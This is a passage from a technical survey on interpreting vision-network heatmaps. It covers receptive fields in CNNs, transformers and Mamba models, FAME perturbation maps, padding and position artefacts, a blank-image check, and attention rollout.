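| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 and 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 and 59 |

If influence in ResNet-50 followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, the 32×32-pixel square under the heatmap's central cell would account for only about 5 percent of the influence inside the image, compared with 2 percent if influence were spread evenly. The square would be the most influential part of the image on average, but nearly all of the influence would come from outside it.

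The theory of random filters predicts the field's size in ResNet-50 fairly well. For this version of the network, it predicts a standard deviation of about 72 pixels without shortcuts and 51 with them, and the measured values lie in between. It predicts the effect of depth less well. Luo and colleagues expected the field to grow with the square root of the number of layers, but ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, has a slightly smaller field.

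The fields were also rougher than a Gaussian, with a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* traces this pattern to filters of odd width that move two positions at a time. A filter of width 3 reads pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it reads pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. These differences add up over several layers. Widening the filters to an even width and retraining removed the pattern. Two neighbouring pixels under the same bright cell can therefore affect it by very different amounts.

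In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how the field grows inside ResNet-50. For each of 5,000 COCO photographs, they calculated the standard deviation of the absolute gradients for the central position at the end of each of the network's four stages. From one stage to the next, the field became 2.29 times as wide on average, while the grid spacing doubled.

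A heatmap from an earlier layer is sharper in pixels, because its cells are smaller and their fields narrower. Measured in cells, however, the field shrinks much less. If its width in pixels grows by a factor of 2.29 per stage, the field in the last grid is only about 1.5 times as many cells wide as in the first. An activation from an earlier layer would still depend on several cells around its own.

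### Transformers and state-space models

The shape of the field varies more between families of networks than within them. Recent comparisons often include state-space models, which process the patches of an image one after another and carry a running summary from each patch to the next. In its simplest form, such a model computes

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the patch at step $t$, $h_t$ is the summary, $y_t$ is the new token, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned. A patch that came $s$ steps earlier reaches the current token through the factor $C A^s B$, so its influence depends on its distance in the reading order.

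Suppose the model scans the patches row by row, the grid is 14 patches wide and $A$ is the single number 0.9. The patch immediately to the left keeps 0.9 of its strength. The patch directly above is just as close in the image but 14 steps back in the scan, so it keeps only 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Scanning by rows therefore favours patches in the same row, and scanning by columns favours those in the same column, so adding the two gives a cross. In Mamba, the design behind most of these vision models, the decay also depends on the image, but the scan order stays fixed.

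Mahatha, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus*, write that a continuous row-by-row scan can also make patches that lie far apart in the image neighbours in the sequence, because the scan jumps from the end of one row to the next. Their design reads along rows, columns and diagonals and resets the summary at the end of every line.

Two papers show these differences in trained models. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged gradients over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, starting from the four most central positions after each model's second block. *MFil-Mamba* (Khadka and Santosh, 2026) drew similar maps of the regions that most influence a model's output.

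| Network | How positions exchange information | After the second block | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | small filters | local | very local |
| DeiT-S | attention between all patches | concentrated around the centre | whole image, strongest at the centre |
| Swin-T | attention within windows | not measured | local |
| Vim-S | scans in two directions | strongly directional | not measured |
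| VMamba-T | scans in four directions | not measured | whole image, with a cross |
| MambaVision-T2 | filters, a one-way scan and attention | not measured | mostly local |

The two sets agree on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. In DeiT-S every patch can influence every token, but the central tokens depended most on the middle of the image. An architecture that doesn't limit how far influence can reach can therefore learn to favour nearby content.

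Both comparisons are images without numerical measurements, and both appear in papers that present a new model with a wider field as an improvement. Peng and colleagues also stopped after the second block, whereas most heatmaps use later layers. They fed the models 512×512-pixel images, although they report accuracy at 224×224. ResNet-50's field looks local compared with a transformer's, but it still extends far beyond one cell of ResNet-50's last grid.

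A one-way scan can make a position's receptive field lopsided. *SF-Mamba* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured squared gradients partway through MambaVision, after its convolutions and first scanning layers but before any attention. The scan had not yet reached the lower part of the image, so the central position had access only to what the convolutions could reach there. A strong activation at this depth can therefore reflect an object far above its position but not one far below. Later attention layers let information flow the other way. Yoshimura and colleagues made this happen earlier by adding a token at each end of the sequence and swapping the two after every scanning layer. With this change, the regions above and below had similar influence.

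### Whether transformer tokens keep their location

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) asked in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* whether a token in the last layer still resembles the image patch at its own position. They compared tokens and patches across many images using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when images that are similar at a given token are also similar at a given patch.

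In the vision transformers tested, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the patch at their own position. Tokens at the edge also resembled other patches along the edge. In ResNet-50, positions in the last grid matched the pixels at the same place much less closely.

Part of the difference came from how the networks compute their class scores. The transformers used a separate classification token, so the patch tokens could still represent their own patches. ResNet-50 averages all positions, so each contributes directly to the class scores. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer that averaged its patch tokens instead, its tokens preserved location less well in the later layers. A result for one transformer may not hold for another that has the same layers but computes its output differently.

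Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields with gradients. ResNet's fields grew gradually with depth, while the transformer's covered most of the image by the middle of the network. The transformer's fields still had a strong peak at the token's own patch, which they attributed to the shortcuts that carry each token's old vector forward.

Resemblance is weaker evidence than influence because a token can resemble its own patch and still depend on others. The 2026 maps of DeiT-S support the finding that a token's own surroundings matter most on average. However, Han and colleagues found exceptions in sparse-autoencoder features that are strongest away from the parts of the image that cause them.

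### FAME: changing the image until an activation fades

FAME, short for Feature Activation Map Explanation, examines one position in one photograph. Zhang and Günther adapted it from a method that one of them had helped develop for attacking face-recognition systems. It changes the image step by step until the activation at the chosen position falls towards zero, and then shows which pixels it had to change:

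$$\bar{x}\leftarrow \bar{x}-\eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|},\qquad \nabla=\frac{\partial}{\partial \bar{x}}\sum_k |f_k(p)|$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the altered image, which starts as the original $x$, and $f_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $p$. The gradient $\nabla$ shows how each pixel affects the total activation at $p$. Dividing the gradient by its largest absolute value makes the most influential pixel change by exactly $\eta$ in each step and all others by less. Zhang and Günther set $\eta$ to 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and took 500 steps.

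To produce the map, FAME takes the absolute difference between the altered and the original image, converts it to greyscale, blurs it with a Gaussian of 7.7 pixels and divides it by its maximum. Because FAME recalculates the gradient after every step, it can follow the activation through a large change, whereas a single gradient describes only the first small change. Mapping all 49 positions of a 7×7 grid takes 24,500 gradient calculations per photograph.

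Zhang and Günther applied FAME to ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear. Some positions in the last grid depended on a small part of the bear, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background around it. The upsampled heatmap shows all these positions as squares of the same size.

They then examined three face-recognition networks of increasing depth, using a profile photograph of a face. In the shallow network, each position in the top row of the grid drew on a fairly fixed region of the image. (The figure labels this network IResNet34, but the paper's list of models has IResNet18.) In IResNet50 and IResNet101, the regions were larger and had shifted, so positions in the top row drew on the centre of the face instead of the area beneath them.

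That shift damages heatmaps more than a wide field does, because a bright cell over the forehead may then be a response to the nose. When a field is wide but centred, a bright cell still marks roughly the right area.

The image border could cause part of the shift. In PyTorch's ResNet-50, the theoretical receptive field of a top-row cell is centred on the image's upper edge, so half of it lies outside the image. If the Gaussian measured at the central position also applied there, the average position of influence in the visible half would be about 51 pixels below the edge, in the second row of cells. This would move the centre of influence inwards by about one cell without learned displacement.

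Face networks also have more freedom to rearrange information than ordinary classifiers. Zhang and Günther note that they pass all the values in the last grid to a further layer instead of averaging them. That layer can treat each position differently. The software also aligns the faces beforehand, so the top row usually covers similar parts of the head, and a network might learn to use those positions for more informative features from elsewhere. A classifier that averages its grid has no separate weights for the top row, so the face result may not apply to it.

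The evidence is a few figures, the main ones showing one bear and one profile face, with the remaining grid positions in the supplement. Zhang and Günther do not report how far the regions move on average or how many positions are affected. Their conclusion that receptive fields keep growing with depth conflicts with the gradient measurements, in which ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 did not have wider fields than ResNet-50. Those measurements covered only the central position and averaged over many images, so both results could be correct.

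Using 500 steps may exaggerate the spread. When Zhang and Günther varied the number of steps, the maps became stable between about 75 and 200, and beyond 300, more steps mainly added background. If the same holds for maps of single positions, some of the background around the bear may come from the number of steps rather than from the network's normal behaviour.

A deeper problem is that an adversarial procedure searches for any change that lowers the activation, including changes that never occur in normal photographs. Suppose an activation equals max(0, *p* − *q*), where *p* and *q* are pixels with values 1 and 0. The activation is strong because *p* is bright, but FAME would darken *p* and brighten *q* by equal amounts, so its map would mark both pixels as equally important. Changing *q* can affect the activation, but someone asking what made it strong would want to know about *p*.

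One experiment suggests that FAME's pixels are not mere artefacts. Zhang and Günther also used FAME to lower a class score directly on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then removed the pixels it ranked highest. Removing the top 10 percent gave a score of 0.43, where a higher number means a larger loss of performance, compared with 0.27 for pixels chosen by Grad-CAM. At 50 percent, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher. FAME's top-ranked pixels therefore mattered to the classifiers, though the experiment tested class scores and not single positions in the grid.

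### What an effective receptive field can miss

An average over many photographs combines the size of the influential region in each photograph with how much that region moves between photographs, and the two variances add. A standard deviation of 63 pixels could mean that every photograph has a region of that width centred on the activation. It could equally mean that each has a compact region with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, typically displaced by about 60 pixels in a direction that varies. A heatmap user would be fairly safe in the first case but badly misled in the second.

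*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* reports that the gradients from a single photograph are sparse, so the smooth Gaussian computed from many photographs may not resemble the gradients from any one of them.

Nearly all the sizes and shapes above also come from the centre of the grid, which is the position least affected by the border and only one of the 49 in ResNet-50's last layer. The field there is likely to look more symmetrical than most. The clearest displacement in FAME's figures was in the top row, which the standard measurement at the centre leaves out.

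Averaging the channels also creates a mismatch with class activation maps, which give the channels different weights. If one channel responds to the animal and another to the grass, their plain average depends on both, while the map for "dog" may depend almost entirely on the animal. To find which pixels produced a bright cell in that map, one should therefore backpropagate from the cell's value for that particular photograph.

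A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose an activation equals the smaller of 1 and a pixel's value *p*, which a network can compute with two ReLU steps. If *p* = 2, changing *p* slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but setting *p* to zero removes the activation completely. The gradient is also zero for every pixel when ReLU has set the chosen activation to zero, even though a different object at the same place might have made it positive.

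Covering the pixel would reveal its influence in the first of these cases, but covering one place at a time can also miss influence. If an activation equals the larger of two pixels and both have the value 1, covering either one changes nothing, and the resulting map would show no influence for either. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy, for example two eyes or four wheels. Finding it requires covering several places together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of places.

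## Activations caused by the image border and by position

Computing gradients or covering squares of the photograph can trace an activation to the pixels that drive it, but some activations would appear whatever the photograph showed. In convolutional networks, many of these come from padding. A 3×3 filter needs a neighbour on every side, and positions at the edge of the grid lack at least one. Most networks therefore add a ring of zeros around each grid before filtering it. Without the ring, every 3×3 layer would shrink the grid by two positions in each dimension. The filters process the zeros like any other values, even though they are not part of the photograph.

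### What an all-zero image activates

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) noticed that the feature maps of a traffic-light detector contained straight lines that matched nothing in the street scenes. To isolate the lines, they gave the detector an all-zero image and averaged the feature maps of each layer.

The first layer's map was constant because its filters multiply zeros by their weights and then add the same learned constant, called a bias, at every position. Padding makes no difference here because it puts zeros next to zeros. The second layer's input is no longer zero, so the ring of zeros around it differs from the values inside. This layer's average map was constant except for a border one position wide, which was darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. Each later layer's input also included the altered border from the layer before, so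 the bands grew thicker and more varied. By the eighth layer they were pronounced and had begun to move inwards, where they resembled the lines in the maps of real scenes.

A single row of positions is enough to reproduce this. Suppose the first layer outputs 1 everywhere, and each later layer adds a position's left neighbour to its own value, subtracts its right neighbour and sets negative results to zero. Away from the edges, the result is always 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At the edges, one neighbour is a padded zero:

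| Layer | Left edge | Middle | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 3 |

After three layers, the last position is three times as active as the middle, and a dark line runs beside it. Laid over a photograph, this map would show a hot spot at the right edge that no pixel caused.

### A traffic light in a blind spot

The detector finds small objects using the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer, each a 45×80 grid. It scores each position for "traffic light" and "background". The all-zero image produced higher background scores and lower traffic-light scores in a band near the top.

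In one real street scene, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light inside this band a score of 7 percent, far below the threshold for reporting it. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down so that the light left the band, the detector gave it a high score. They then made test images, each with one traffic light in a different place, and the detector failed exactly where the band was.

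The weak activation over the light correctly reflected the detector's failure to detect it. But an engineer who took the map as evidence about the scene might look for something unusual in the light's colour or background, when the cause was its position.

Alsallakh and colleagues then filled the margins with mirrored values instead of zeros. The detector could now find lights in the former blind spot. Retraining it with mirrored margins raised its average precision, which rewards finding more lights with fewer false alarms, from 49.6 to 57.0 percent. (A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together.)

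### Why a 224-pixel image gets padding on one side only

The bands differ from side to side partly because many networks use the padding unevenly. If a grid is $n$ positions wide, with $p$ padded positions on each side, a filter of width $k$ and stride $s$ produces $m$ outputs and reads $u$ of the $n+2p$ available positions:

$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{n+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1,\qquad u=s(m-1)+k$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For example, when $n=224$, a 3×3 filter with stride 2 and one padded position at each end of the row produces 112 outputs. These cover 225 of the padded row's 226 positions, including the left padding but not the right. When $n=225$, the filter produces 113 outputs, which cover all 227 positions.

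With 224-pixel images, ResNets leave some of the right and bottom padding unused at each of their five halvings. For example, the first filter is 7×7 with three padded positions per side, but it reads three zeros on the left and only two on the right. The padding is used evenly only if each grid is one position narrower than twice the next one. A 225-pixel image meets this condition, giving widths of 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8. With five halvings, so does any image whose width is one more than a multiple of 32.

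During training on 224-pixel images, the filters in these layers overlap the zero padding more often on the left and top than on the right and bottom. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters of each layer in three ResNets supplied with PyTorch and found clear asymmetry in a few layers next to those that halve the resolution. Retraining with 225-pixel images removed most of it. Asymmetric filters can shift the region that drives an activation, but the shift may be small because only a few layers were clearly asymmetric.

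The retrained networks were also slightly more accurate on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy with 224 pixels | Accuracy with 225 pixels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

The extra row and column contained only a constant value, and Alsallakh and colleagues chose their side at random. All five networks improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but part of the gain may have come from the last grid growing from 7×7 to 8×8 positions. VGG-16 halves its grid with 2×2 pooling and no padding, and its average filters stayed nearly symmetric even at an input size that did not divide evenly.

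### Unequal numbers of paths

Padding also affects how much pixels near the edge can contribute. In a 3×3 layer, an interior pixel enters nine sums. A corner pixel enters four with zero padding and only one without padding. To measure this effect through a whole network, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight to 1 and calculated the gradient of the sum of the last grid with respect to each pixel. This gradient counts the paths from the pixel to all positions in the last grid, whereas in Luo and colleagues' simplest case it counts the paths to a single activation.

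For three layers of width-3 filters along one row, the counts are:

| Padding | What fills the margin | Outermost pixel | Second pixel | Interior pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing, so the grid shrinks | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Zero | zeros | 13 | 22 | 27 |
| Mirror, repeating the edge | the outermost value | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Mirror, not repeating the edge | the second value | 17 | 33 | 27 |
| Circular | the value at the opposite edge | 27 | 27 | 27 |

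In two dimensions, the path counts for the two axes multiply. With zero padding, a corner pixel has 169 paths to the output, compared with 729 for an interior pixel. Without padding, the corner pixel has only one. The same object can therefore influence the output less at the edge of a photograph than in the middle. Alsallakh and colleagues expect this to matter less for ImageNet, where objects are mostly away from the edge, than for detecting small objects that can appear anywhere in a scene.

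Uneven padding also makes the counts asymmetric. In ResNet-50, pixels at the bottom and right of a 256-pixel image have fewer paths than those at the top and left, while the counts for a 257-pixel image are symmetric.

A heatmap can be misleading near the border even when circular padding makes a convolution use every pixel equally often. A cell at the left edge is then computed partly from pixels at the right edge of the photograph, so a bright spot on the left may be a response to an object on the right.

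### How networks obtain position from the border

In principle, a convolution followed by global pooling should produce the same output wherever an object appears. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that zero padding lets the output depend on position even in a tiny network. They placed the same image patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a single 5×5 filter, followed by ReLU and global max pooling, to tell the two cases apart, which it did with perfect accuracy.

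The pooled value can depend on where a bright pixel is in the image. Suppose the image has a single bright pixel and the filter's only non-zero weight is in its bottom right corner. The filter then copies each pixel to a position two rows up and two columns to the left. If the bright pixel is in the bottom right corner of the image, its copy stays inside the grid and the maximum is high, but if it is in the top left corner, its copy would land outside the grid and the maximum is zero.

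Kayhan and van Gemert also tested how far from the border networks can still distinguish positions. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels, put each in the top left or bottom right of a black square and surrounded the square with black margins of up to 512 pixels. BagNet-33, which has a small receptive field, failed far from the border. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a margin of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from any pixel in a 224×224 image to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels). Networks with frozen ImageNet filters could do this at wider margins than networks with frozen random filters, so ordinary training strengthens the effect.

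These networks had an incentive to find position, because the task was to report it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for it in ordinary classifiers. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a ramp that rises from the left edge to the right. The target ramp was the same for every photograph, so the content could not help. They scored the result by its rank correlation with the true ramp, where 1 is a perfect match:

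| Input to the extra layer | Photographs | Black image | White image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 feature maps | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-152 feature maps | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The feature maps therefore contained the position signal even when the image had no content. In VGG-16, the signal grew with depth, from a correlation of 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the fifth. Most heatmaps use the last grid, where position was easiest to recover.

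Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, which Islam and colleagues took as evidence that padding was the source of the position information. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020) objected to such comparisons in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* Removing the padding also shrinks VGG-16's last grid from 7×7 positions to a single one, which alone could harm any result.

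The later study *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this problem by training small five-layer networks with several kinds of padding that all preserve the size of the grid. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, and about 0.21 or 0.22 when the margin repeated or mirrored values near the edge. Zero padding creates an artificial edge around the image. Circular padding often creates a weaker one, because it joins opposite sides of the photograph, which seldom match.

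### When position helps the task

Position may be useful to a network because, in photographs, the sky is usually at the top and the main object near the middle. In 2020, Islam and colleagues trained VGG networks to label every pixel of a scene. The score for overlap with the correct labels was 23.1 percent with zero padding and 12.3 percent without it. Murase and colleagues' objection also applies to this comparison, because the unpadded network had a much smaller grid.

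Murase and colleagues tested the value of position more directly by adding two input channels that contained each pixel's coordinates. They used medical scans, in which the same organ appears in roughly the same place. The coordinates raised the overlap score of a four-layer network that outlined lungs and hearts in chest X-rays from slightly above 0.5 to about 0.9. For U-Net, a much larger network, they made no useful difference on clean X-rays (0.965 compared with 0.967 without them) but helped when the images were noisy. Replacing zero padding with mirrored padding also didn't change U-Net's results on clean images. A network can therefore encode position in its feature maps without relying on it much.

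Islam and colleagues (2021) found a clearer dependence on padding. They pasted small photographs at random places on large white canvases and trained ResNet-18 to classify the photographs. On canvases 13 times as wide and high as the photographs, it reached 79.7 percent accuracy with zero padding and 24.9 percent without, even though interpolation kept the grids the same size. They expect position information to hurt performance in other tasks, such as recognizing textures, where the answer should not depend on location.

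An activation at the image border can affect the output without reflecting the image content beneath it. Deleting the activation might lower the score, which would show that the model uses it, while changing the pixels under it might do nothing. A test that only deletes the activation would therefore wrongly confirm the heatmap.

### Position signals in patch tokens

Vision transformers have no padding between layers, but they include position signals by design, because attention treats its tokens as an unordered set and could not otherwise distinguish the top of an image from the bottom. Absolute encodings add a position vector to each token before the first layer. Rotary encodings leave the tokens unchanged and rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so the similarity of a query and a key depends on the offset between their patches.

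Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, examined four models of each type. They trained sparse autoencoders on the tokens entering the third block of layers in the models with absolute encodings. About 20 of the 3,840 features responded to position, most of them in a band one or two rows high or one or two columns wide. A heatmap of such a feature would show the same stripe in every photograph.

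Mannes and colleagues tested whether the classifiers used these features by swapping the features' values between patches. Swapping values between the same position in two different images lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so the values contained almost no information about image content. Swapping them between different positions in one image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more. The models therefore relied heavily on features that encoded only a patch's position.

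The rotary models had no comparable features. A simple classifier could still predict a patch's row and column from its token, with 95 to 100 percent accuracy at the image border but only 14 to 56 percent in the interior. Offsets between patches are not enough to determine absolute position, so these models appear to use the border as a reference point, much as convolutional networks do.

People who visualize patch tokens usually take them from the last layer. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tokens still encode position, mainly using 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same in every direction. They fitted a linear formula to predict a patch's coordinates from its token and scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

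| Model | Training | Position encoding | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | without labels | rotary | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, small | without labels | absolute | 0.86 |
| Masked autoencoder | without labels | absolute | 0.79 |
| SAM | to outline objects | absolute | 0.77 |
| DeiT | to classify | absolute | 0.21 |
| CLIP | to match images and captions | absolute | 0.12 |
| ImageNet classifier | to classify | absolute | 0.07 |

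Some DINOv2 channels formed a smooth ramp across the image regardless of what it showed. On white noise, the DINOv2 score was 0.89, slightly higher than on the microscope images. The classifiers' low scores do not contradict Mannes and colleagues, who edited tokens near the input, because a classifier can use position in its early layers and retain little of it in its last layer.

When Pawlowsky and colleagues grouped similar DINOv2 tokens to divide microscope images into materials, the bias made the groups in some images follow position instead of material. Setting the four most positional channels to zero barely reduced the bias, lowering $R^2$ only from 0.86 to 0.84.

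They had more success with another position encoding, called ALiBi, which lowers the attention score of two patches in proportion to the distance between them:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot\kappa_j}{\sqrt d}-m\,D_{ij}$$

The first term is the usual comparison of query and key. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the patches, and $m$ sets the weight given to distance. Pawlowsky and colleagues measured distance as if opposite edges of the image touched, so all patch positions are equivalent. They replaced DINOv2's position encoding with this one and trained the modified model to reproduce the original's tokens. $R^2$ fell to −0.06 on the microscope images and from 0.71 to 0.26 on photographs of textures, some of which have real gradients. The modified model did about as well as the original at labelling objects in ordinary photographs, but its tokens represented very large objects less coherently.

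A token can also change when its patch moves. In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) cut two overlapping crops from the same image and compared the tokens of the shared area. For DINOv2, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.68 at the smallest shift and 0.53 at the largest. For BEiT, which uses relative positions, it stayed above 0.999. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to position because the shared pixels were identical, but position may not explain all of it, since the crops had different surroundings and attention can bring information from these into the tokens. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder's representations of the same content at different places became more alike in later layers but remained distinguishable.

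Position can also bias attention weights. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) describes a toy model that learned to tell which of two objects was on the left. One of its heads gave more attention to whichever object was on the right. The model needed this bias for its task, but the larger weight did not mean the object itself was more relevant.

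The most direct demonstration in a transformer comes from a system for compressing images, described in *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The system is designed to keep only the patch tokens that add the most information to a few tokens describing the whole image. Nearly half of the patch tokens it kept were at the left and right edges, and it still tended to keep tokens there when given a white image, a black image or random noise.

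All patches of a blank white or black image are identical, so only position can make their tokens differ. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edge tokens mark where each row begins and ends after the model turns the grid into a sequence. The blank images do not test that explanation, because they would produce the same pattern if the edges stood out for some other reason. Whatever the reason, many of the tokens selected in a photograph are not its most informative parts.

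### The blank-image check

These experiments suggest a cheap test for any heatmap, which takes only a few extra runs of the network:

1. Make blank images of exactly the same size as the photograph, since a single pixel can change how the network uses its padding. Include an image that is zero after the usual colour normalization (often a mid-grey), as well as black, white and random noise.
2. Record the same layer and channels as for the photograph. For a CAM, use the same class.
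3. Draw all maps on one colour scale instead of dividing each by its own maximum.
4. For a network with mirrored or circular padding, average the maps of many noise images, because a constant image gives a constant map. Alsallakh and colleagues used 30.
5. Shift the photograph by a few grid cells and run it again. A response to content should move with it, while a padding band should stay where it is.

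Averaging the maps of many real photographs works much less well than using blank images. The average also shows persistent bands, but mixes them with patterns in the scenes themselves, such as roads at the bottom of street photographs.

If a bright area also appears at the same place and strength on the blank images, the photograph's content probably did not cause it. It is tempting to subtract the blank map and keep the rest. For a CAM, the subtraction has an exact meaning:

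$$\sum_{x,y}\Big(M_c^{\text{photo}}(x,y)-M_c^{\text{blank}}(x,y)\Big)=S_c^{\text{photo}}-S_c^{\text{blank}}$$

The corrected map divides the difference between the two class scores among the grid cells. It removes any activation that is the same in both images, such as a constant band along the border.

It does not undo the effect of the border on responses to content. Suppose an activation equals max(0, *c* + *b* − 1), where *c* is the response to the content and *b* is the contribution of the border. An object with *c* = 2 appears in three places:

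| Place | *b* | Photograph | Blank image | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright band | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dark band | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same object produces twice as much activation in the bright band as in the interior, and none in the dark band. The dark band doesn't show up in this blank map because the activation is zero both there and in the interior. Finding such a blind spot requires moving a real object across the image, as Alsallakh and colleagues did with the traffic light.

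Subtraction is even less reliable in transformers, where the attention weights depend on the image, so the position signal mixes differently for each photograph. Zeroing DINOv2's most positional channels also has only a weak effect, which suggests that position is spread over many other channels. Unusually long token vectors in plain background areas are a separate problem. They depend on the image, so a blank image may not reproduce them.

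The blank map may also overstate the problem, because blank images are rare in training and networks can respond to them unusually. When a model does use position, as Mannes and colleagues' classifiers do, subtracting the blank map removes a signal that affects the output.

If a model's activation map for a blank image is uniform, that does not prove that the bright cells in its map for a photograph lie over the parts of the photograph that caused them. The classifier with the transposed grid could pass this check, because swapping the rows and columns of a uniform map changes nothing.

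## Transformer tokens that stop describing their own patch

In some vision transformers, a few patch tokens lose most of their information about their own patch and instead hold information about the whole image. These tokens often lie over plain sky or wall, and attention maps can be brightest there.

### Attention to a token and attention to its pixels

In each layer, attention adds its mixture of values to a token, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a result it computes from that token alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. By the last layer, much of a token's vector may have come from other patches.

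Each layer computes its values from these running totals, not from the pixels. Suppose an image has two patches, one of a dog and one of grass. In the first layer, the grass token gives all its attention to the dog token, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives all its attention to the grass token. A map of the last layer's attention is bright only on the grass, but part of what the classification token receives from the grass token describes the dog.

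### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to correct for this mixing by following the attention back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for language models. They simplified a layer to $V+WV=(W+I)V$, where the rows of $V$ are the tokens, $W$ is the attention matrix and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the old vectors that the layer keeps. Each row of $W+I$ sums to two, so they halved it:

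$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12\,\bar A_l+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

$\bar A_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $L$ is the number of layers. $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final vector that rollout assigns to input token $j$. The heatmap is the classification token's row of $R$, laid out as a grid.

In the dog and grass example, rollout assigns a quarter of the classification token to the dog, a quarter to the grass and half to the classification token's own starting vector. The dog, which was missing from the last layer's map, is as bright as the grass in the rollout map.

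This calculation assumes that tokens mix linearly, in proportion to their attention weights. It ignores the MLPs and the length and direction of the value vectors. If the first layer's MLP erased everything the grass token held about grass, the output would depend only on the dog, but rollout would still give the dog and the grass equal shares. These shares also cannot be negative, so rollout cannot show one patch cancelling another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for the rollout matrix, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

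It is also an assumption that half of each token's vector skips attention in every layer. At that rate, the path that skips every attention step keeps only 1/4,096 of a patch's starting vector after 12 layers, although tokens that attend to themselves keep more. Raghu and colleagues found strong gradient peaks at each token's own patch, which suggests that real models often preserve a larger share.

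Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that judges sentiment, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because of the simplifying assumptions.

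*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the same half-and-half formula to vision transformers and notes that rollout does not target a particular class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map whichever animal the user asks about.

### Tokens with unusually long vectors

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some patch tokens hardly describe their patches in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. LOST, an algorithm that uses a transformer's tokens to find objects, had worked well on the earlier DINO but poorly on DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps also had isolated bright spots in the background, which DINO's did not.

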